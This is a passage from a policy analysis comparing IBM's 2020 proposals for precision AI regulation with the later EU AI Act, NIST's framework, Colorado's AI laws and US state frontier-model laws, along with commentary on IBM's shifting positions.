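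Krishna still wanted governments to regulate high-risk uses, but he opposed licences for AI. He compared AI with semiconductors. Governments regulate when, where and how people use chips, but have never required a licence to invent a new one. He thought licensing would raise costs and entrench a few large companies.

The examples of liability in "Precision Regulation for Artificial Intelligence" are fairly easy because each involves a known use. The paper does not address how much responsibility the maker of a general-purpose model should bear if a customer adapts it for lending and the product discriminates.

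### What the law now requires

The EU's AI Act, as adopted, treats a finished system separately from the model inside it. For high-risk systems, IBM got much of what it had requested. Under the European Commission's text of Article 25, as amended in 2026, a company becomes the provider, in the EU's sense, if it puts its name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes another system's purpose so that the system becomes high-risk. The original provider then loses that status for that system.

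The original company must still give its successor technical documentation, describe known limitations and failure modes, and provide access for testing. It can avoid this obligation by clearly specifying that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one, so the law keeps a version of the disclaimer that Kak and colleagues opposed. Companies that supply models or tools for high-risk systems must also agree in writing what information and access they will provide, with an exception for open-source tools. MLex's *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties* reported a provisional agreement among parliamentary officials to extend the cooperation duties to makers of general-purpose models and penalise breaches. The main high-risk rules take effect only in December 2027 and August 2028, according to Axios' *Europe's AI Act gets real* (2026).

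IBM did not get its blanket exemption for suppliers of pre-trained models. The European Commission's text of Article 53 requires anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market to do the following:

- document how they trained, tested and evaluated the model, for the authorities to see on request;
- explain its capabilities and limitations to companies that want to build on it;
- adopt a policy for complying with copyright law;
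- publish a summary of the training content.

The two documentation duties do not apply to open-source models unless those models pose "systemic risk", meaning the risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models.

The law presumes that a model belongs to this most advanced class if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Its developer must test it adversarially, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. These duties apply whatever the customer does with the model. They depend on the model's capabilities, for which computing power is a rough proxy, so they depart from IBM's principle of regulating only uses.

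The Commission's guidelines, which are not legally binding, also cover cases in which two companies have trained the same model. A company that modifies another's general-purpose model becomes a provider (EU sense) of a model only if it uses more than a third of the original training computation. If the original took 3 × 10^24 operations, the second company would need more than 10^24. Most customers will use far less, so they will have no duties as model makers, though they may still be responsible for the systems they build. The rule is crude, since a little extra training could change a model's behaviour considerably, but it is much clearer than IBM's division between providers and owners.

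In *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, Teichmann (2026) divides the parties more finely into foundation model providers, fine-tuners, integrators and deployers. He allocates duties among them using principles that include control, foreseeability and benefit.

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later, according to its announcement *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Article 101, as published by the Commission, allows fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission's AI Office can also arrange independent evaluations of models, including access to their source code, according to Lawfare's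 *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. In 2021, IBM opposed giving market surveillance authorities similar access.

IBM has signed the voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models. Kroet (2025) reported that it was among the first 26 or so companies to do so, and the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists it as a signatory. Following the code gives a company a recognised way to show that it complies with the Act, which it would otherwise have to prove by other means. Because the duties bind model makers whether or not they sign, IBM's signature is weak evidence that it likes them. But the code is for providers (EU sense) of general-purpose models, so by signing it IBM publicly accepted a role that its 2021 clause would have spared suppliers of pre-trained models.

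Three American states have also passed laws that bind large developers of frontier models (the most advanced general-purpose models), regardless of how the models are used. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires these developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. It will require them to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster notes in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) that it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of these developers, beginning in 2028.

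## How was the paper received, and what became of its proposals?

The trade press mostly described the paper without judging it. VentureBeat's *IBM unveils Policy Lab, advocates precision regulation of AI* summarised the framework, and CIO Dive reported it alongside the calls for regulation that Google and Microsoft made the same week. Brody and Carville placed IBM's rules between what industry would write alone and what governments might impose. They also noted that leading the debate gave IBM a chance to look like a leader in advanced technology again, which it had not been for years.

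Detailed criticism of the paper is hard to find. Most commentary in January and February 2020 was about technology companies in general, so it applies to IBM's paper only by inference.

### What commentators made of the industry's calls for regulation

Martin Sokalski, who worked on emerging technology risks at the consultancy KPMG, told TechTarget that the companies' calls for regulation appeared genuine. He thought customers were slow to adopt AI because they could not understand its results, and that regulation could help them trust it without becoming data scientists. His colleague Traci Gusher said organisations expected regulation and wanted to know what it would look like. Both had clients who would need advice on any new rules, but Sokalski's explanation is plausible and matches IBM's own account of why it wanted regulation. IBM could have sincerely supported regulation that would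 also help it sell its products.

Kharpal (2020), a technology journalist at CNBC, was more suspicious. In *Big Tech's calls for more regulation*, he argued that large companies saw regulation as a chance to increase their dominance. He cited the General Data Protection Regulation as a precedent, arguing that it cost so much to comply with that it helped Google and Facebook strengthen their hold on European advertising. The version of his column in City A.M. mentions Rometty's support for rules on how people use AI, but not IBM's paper.

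His argument fits some of the paper's duties better than others. Hagemann and Leclerc wanted every provider and owner to appoint an ethics official, which would cost a start-up proportionally far more than it would cost IBM. Most of the other duties shrink as the risk falls, so a small company with a harmless product would have little else to do. But a small company selling software to screen job applicants would face nearly all the duties, and an established supplier might well gain in that market.

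Other journalists doubted that the executives would accept rules they had not shaped. Zakrzewski (2020), in *The Technology 202*, a Washington Post newsletter, used Pichai as an example of Silicon Valley executives embracing regulation "as long as the rules are written on their terms". According to the South China Morning Post's *Tech CEOs in Davos dodge issues by warning audiences about AI*, executives had found it easier to discuss the dangers of AI than their own record on privacy. The newspaper listed Rometty among those calling for common rules and quoted Stefan Heumann, of the Berlin think tank Stiftung Neue Verantwortung, who said that companies should not have to choose between ethics and profit and that political institutions should set and enforce the rules. Heumann was not discussing IBM's paper, but his point points to a weakness in it, since Hagemann and Leclerc leave the first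 risk rating to the company and do not say who would enforce the rules.

Brennan, Kak and Myers West (2025), all of the AI Now Institute, made a harsher version of this criticism in *The Storm Clouds Looming Past the State Moratorium*, arguing that companies support weak rules to head off stronger ones. Their main example dates from 2019, when campaigners wanted to ban police use of facial recognition and several technology companies switched from resisting regulation to claiming to support it. Washington state then passed a Microsoft-backed law that provided for optional audits and consultation instead of a ban.

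Brennan and colleagues do not name IBM. IBM's November 2019 essay on facial recognition partly fits their description, because it appeared in the same debate and opposed blanket bans. But it also called for export controls and mandatory public reports from police forces, which go beyond optional audits.

### The European Union

The European Commission's *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020) came out on 19 February, four weeks after IBM's paper, and has much in common with it. According to Hunton's *European Commission Publishes Plans for Regulation of AI*, the Commission suggested that responsibility should fall on whoever is best equipped to address a risk. This is nearly IBM's test of who "has better control". The Commission also reserved its strictest requirements for high-risk applications.

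The Commission identified high-risk applications differently from IBM. Inside Privacy's *European Commission’s White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* explains that an application had to meet two conditions, one of which was belonging to a high-risk sector. The law would list all such sectors, and the Commission's examples included healthcare, transport and energy. IBM's paper contains no such list. The Commission also wanted a compulsory assessment of every high-risk application before it went on sale, whereas IBM left the assessment to each company.

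These similarities are poor evidence of IBM's influence. Leaked drafts contained the high-risk category before IBM published its paper, and IBM had advised a European expert committee, so either side could have influenced the other.

The European Union's later AI Act makes several of the duties IBM proposed compulsory, though most are not yet in force. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, an amendment adopted in July 2026, postponed the high-risk rules from August 2026. The rules for uses such as employment, education and credit assessment will now apply from 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. The rules for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, will apply from 2 August 2028.

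The law was delayed mainly because the technical standards were late, as were the national authorities that would supervise companies. As a result, job applicants will wait sixteen months longer for the law's protection. IBM's approach has the same practical problem, since it relied on standards in much the same way. Writing every technical test into the law might have taken just as long, but companies would at least have had a fixed date to meet.

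The disclosure rules in Article 50 have applied since 2 August 2026, according to Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. Companies whose generative systems were already on the market had until 2 December to start marking AI-generated output. These rules go further than IBM's 2020 proposal, under which a low-risk system might need no disclosure. For example, the company behind a restaurant chatbot must now make sure diners know they are talking to a machine, unless this is obvious.

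The July amendment also addresses a problem with bias testing that Hagemann and Leclerc did not mention. A company cannot compare a system's results for different ethnic groups unless it knows who belongs to which group, and European privacy law restricts the use of such data. The amendment lets more companies, including those that deploy high-risk systems, use this data to find and correct bias. They may do so only if other data, such as synthetic data, would not work, and they must delete the sensitive data afterwards. The amendment does not require these additional companies to test for bias.

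Finally, the EU extended its list of banned practices, a category missing from IBM's paper. The new bans cover AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. A company that sells a general image generator can break the ban if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the company lacks adequate safeguards. A deployer breaks it only by using a system to produce such material. These rules broadly divide responsibility according to control over the system, as IBM had proposed, but they also hold the maker of a general tool responsible for a use it never intended.

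### NIST and Colorado

The closest match in the United States to the standards IBM requested is the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023 by NIST, which Hagemann and Leclerc had named as a suitable body. The framework describes how an organisation can identify, measure and manage the risks of its AI systems. In early 2020 Sokalski had told TechTarget that common governance frameworks would appear in the more advanced economies within two to three years, and his timing was about right. He did not expect binding global regulation within a decade.

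IBM published its approach to implementing the framework in September 2023. The liability safe harbour that IBM had also suggested would have to come from a legislature, because NIST has no power to grant it.

Colorado did something similar in its AI Act of 2024. A company had a defence against the state attorney general if it found and corrected its own violation and otherwise followed NIST's framework or a comparable one. The act also required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to use reasonable care, and it required annual impact assessments, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*.

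The Colorado AI Act never took effect. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) reports that Governor Jared Polis signed a narrower law to replace it on 14 May 2026. The new law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), drops the duty of care and the impact assessments. It contains no defence for following standards, and complying with it does not excuse a breach of any other law.

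Most of what remains is disclosure about "consequential decisions" in areas such as employment, lending, housing, insurance and education. A bank that uses software to score loan applicants would have to tell them before making a decision. If it rejected someone, it would have 30 days to explain in plain language what part the software played. The applicant could then correct factual errors in the data and ask a person to reconsider the decision, to the extent "commercially reasonable". IBM's 2020 paper did not propose a right to human review.

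The developer must tell the bank the software's purpose, the kinds of data used to train it and its known limitations. Both companies must keep records for at least three years. If the software leads to unlawful discrimination, each company bears its share of the fault, and neither can use a contract to pass liability for its own conduct to the other. However, the developer is not liable for a use that it neither intended nor advertised. These rules develop the idea of responsibility according to control much more fully than Hagemann and Leclerc did.

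The law also excludes general chatbots that are not intended or marketed for consequential decisions and whose terms of use forbid using them for such decisions. Kak and colleagues had objected to a similar disclaimer in Europe.

The law applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027, but a legal challenge by the AI company xAI could delay it. As of June 2026, a court had suspended enforcement until 14 days after it ruled on xAI's planned request for an injunction, according to LawFuel. xAI would not file that request until the state had finished writing its detailed rules.

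The following table compares IBM's proposals with both laws.

| IBM's 2020 proposal | EU AI Act | Colorado's 2026 law |
|---|---|---|
| Lead AI ethics official | Not required | Not required |
| Risk assessment | Compulsory for high-risk systems, starting in December 2027 | Not required |
| Disclosure | Compulsory since August 2026 for chatbots and AI-generated content, among other cases | Notice before a consequential decision |
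| Explanation | A right to an explanation of some high-risk decisions | A plain account of the system's role after an unfavourable decision |
| Bias testing | Compulsory for makers of high-risk systems, starting in December 2027 | Not required |
| Protection for following standards | Authorities presume that the company complies with the Act | None |

The presumption in the EU column is weaker than IBM's safe harbour. It helps a company show that it has complied with the AI Act, but does not protect the company from claims under other laws.

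Neither law requires companies to appoint an ethics official, the first duty on IBM's list. As the nearest equivalent, the AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems to set out which managers and staff are responsible for compliance. Legislators could have gone further, since the General Data Protection Regulation already requires many organisations to appoint a data protection officer. Requiring an ethics official was the least popular of the five measures in IBM's poll.

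### IBM's own conduct

In June 2020, less than five months after the paper, IBM told members of Congress that it would no longer offer general-purpose facial recognition software. The decision is consistent with IBM's 2019 essay, which wanted suppliers to keep facial matching away from governments that abuse human rights. It is harder to reconcile with the idea that the danger lies only in particular uses, because IBM withdrew the general tool and did not just refuse the worst uses. One good reason to withdraw such a tool is that a supplier cannot reliably control what customers do with it, which is also an argument for regulating the supplier. However, a company can leave a market without believing that the law should make others do the same.

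In IBM's *RFI on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan*, a letter to the Trump administration dated 28 February 2025, Montgomery repeated the main ideas of the 2020 paper. She argued that rules should focus on the riskiest uses, separate the duties of developers and deployers, and draw on industry standards. She also supported defining prohibited uses and disclosing the datasets used to train a model, both of which go beyond the 2020 paper.

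IBM had retreated on impact assessments, though. In 2023 Montgomery asked the Senate to make them mandatory for high-risk uses. In the 2025 letter she called for "voluntary impact assessments (not mandatory third-party audits)" and for companies to be open about their own testing. The letter conflicts with her 2023 testimony but is compatible with the 2020 paper, which did not require audits either.

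However, *Government and Regulatory Affairs*, a page on IBM's website that was still online in August 2026, supports "regular audits of algorithms and public reporting on their impacts". The page refers to 2023 as "last year", so it probably predates the letter. IBM does not specify who should carry out the audits, so a company's own staff might be enough.

IBM's view of export controls had also shifted. In 2019 it wanted the United States to add facial recognition to its export control list, but in its 2025 letter it asked that future controls focus on hardware instead of software or model weights (the numbers a model learns in training). That request mainly concerned open-source models, so IBM might still make an exception for facial recognition, but the letter does not include one.

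Montgomery also asked for a federal law that would override state AI laws and impose only "light touch" requirements for transparency and documentation. Three months later, Brennan and colleagues warned against nearly this combination. IBM had a fair point about cost, since companies operating nationally would otherwise have to follow conflicting definitions and duties. A strict federal law would also solve that problem, but IBM was not asking for one. Colorado's new law, which focuses on consequential decisions and documentation, is fairly close in content to what IBM wanted, but it is still a state law of the kind IBM asked Congress to override.

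The political climate probably influenced the letter, in which IBM endorsed "a permissive regulatory regime". According to Washington Technology's *Inside industry's wishlist for a new national AI strategy*, some of the main themes in companies' submissions matched the administration's pro-industry position. But Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, told the administration that AI needed well-designed regulation and stronger competition law. IBM could also have repeated its 2023 request for mandatory assessments.

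Krishna was blunter about Europe in November 2026. In IANS's *India ready to play a bigger role on global AI stage* (2026), he said that Europe was the only place where governments "regulate so hard that innovation becomes hard", and that over-regulation there had left "no ecosystem at all". He praised India for avoiding the same mistake. A month earlier, in IANS's *India regulating AI without stifling innovation and investment* (2026), Sandip Patel, who heads IBM in India and South Asia, also praised India's approach, while calling AI governance "very, very critical".

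The 2020 paper warned against "cumbersome" new requirements, so a complaint about excessive regulation does not contradict it. Krishna's example is harder to explain, because IBM had supported the AI Act's risk-based design in 2021 and the Act's high-risk rules were still more than a year from taking effect when he spoke. Those rules could have discouraged investment in advance, or he could have meant Europe's other technology laws, but he did not identify the rules. India's guidelines set out principles and recommend reviewing existing laws for gaps, whereas Hagemann and Leclerc had wanted governments to move beyond principles.

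The Policy Lab appears to be dormant. In April 2026, IBM's policy site still invited visitors to subscribe to the Lab's fortnightly newsletter, but the newest item on the site's front page dated from January 2024. IBM's more recent government affairs page does not mention the Lab and lists Leclerc as director of EU affairs. Hagemann was still the Lab's co-director in 2024, according to BBB National Programs' *Ryan Hagemann*. When he published IBM's Action Plan letter on LinkedIn in March 2025, Washington Technology identified him only as the company's global AI policy issue lead.
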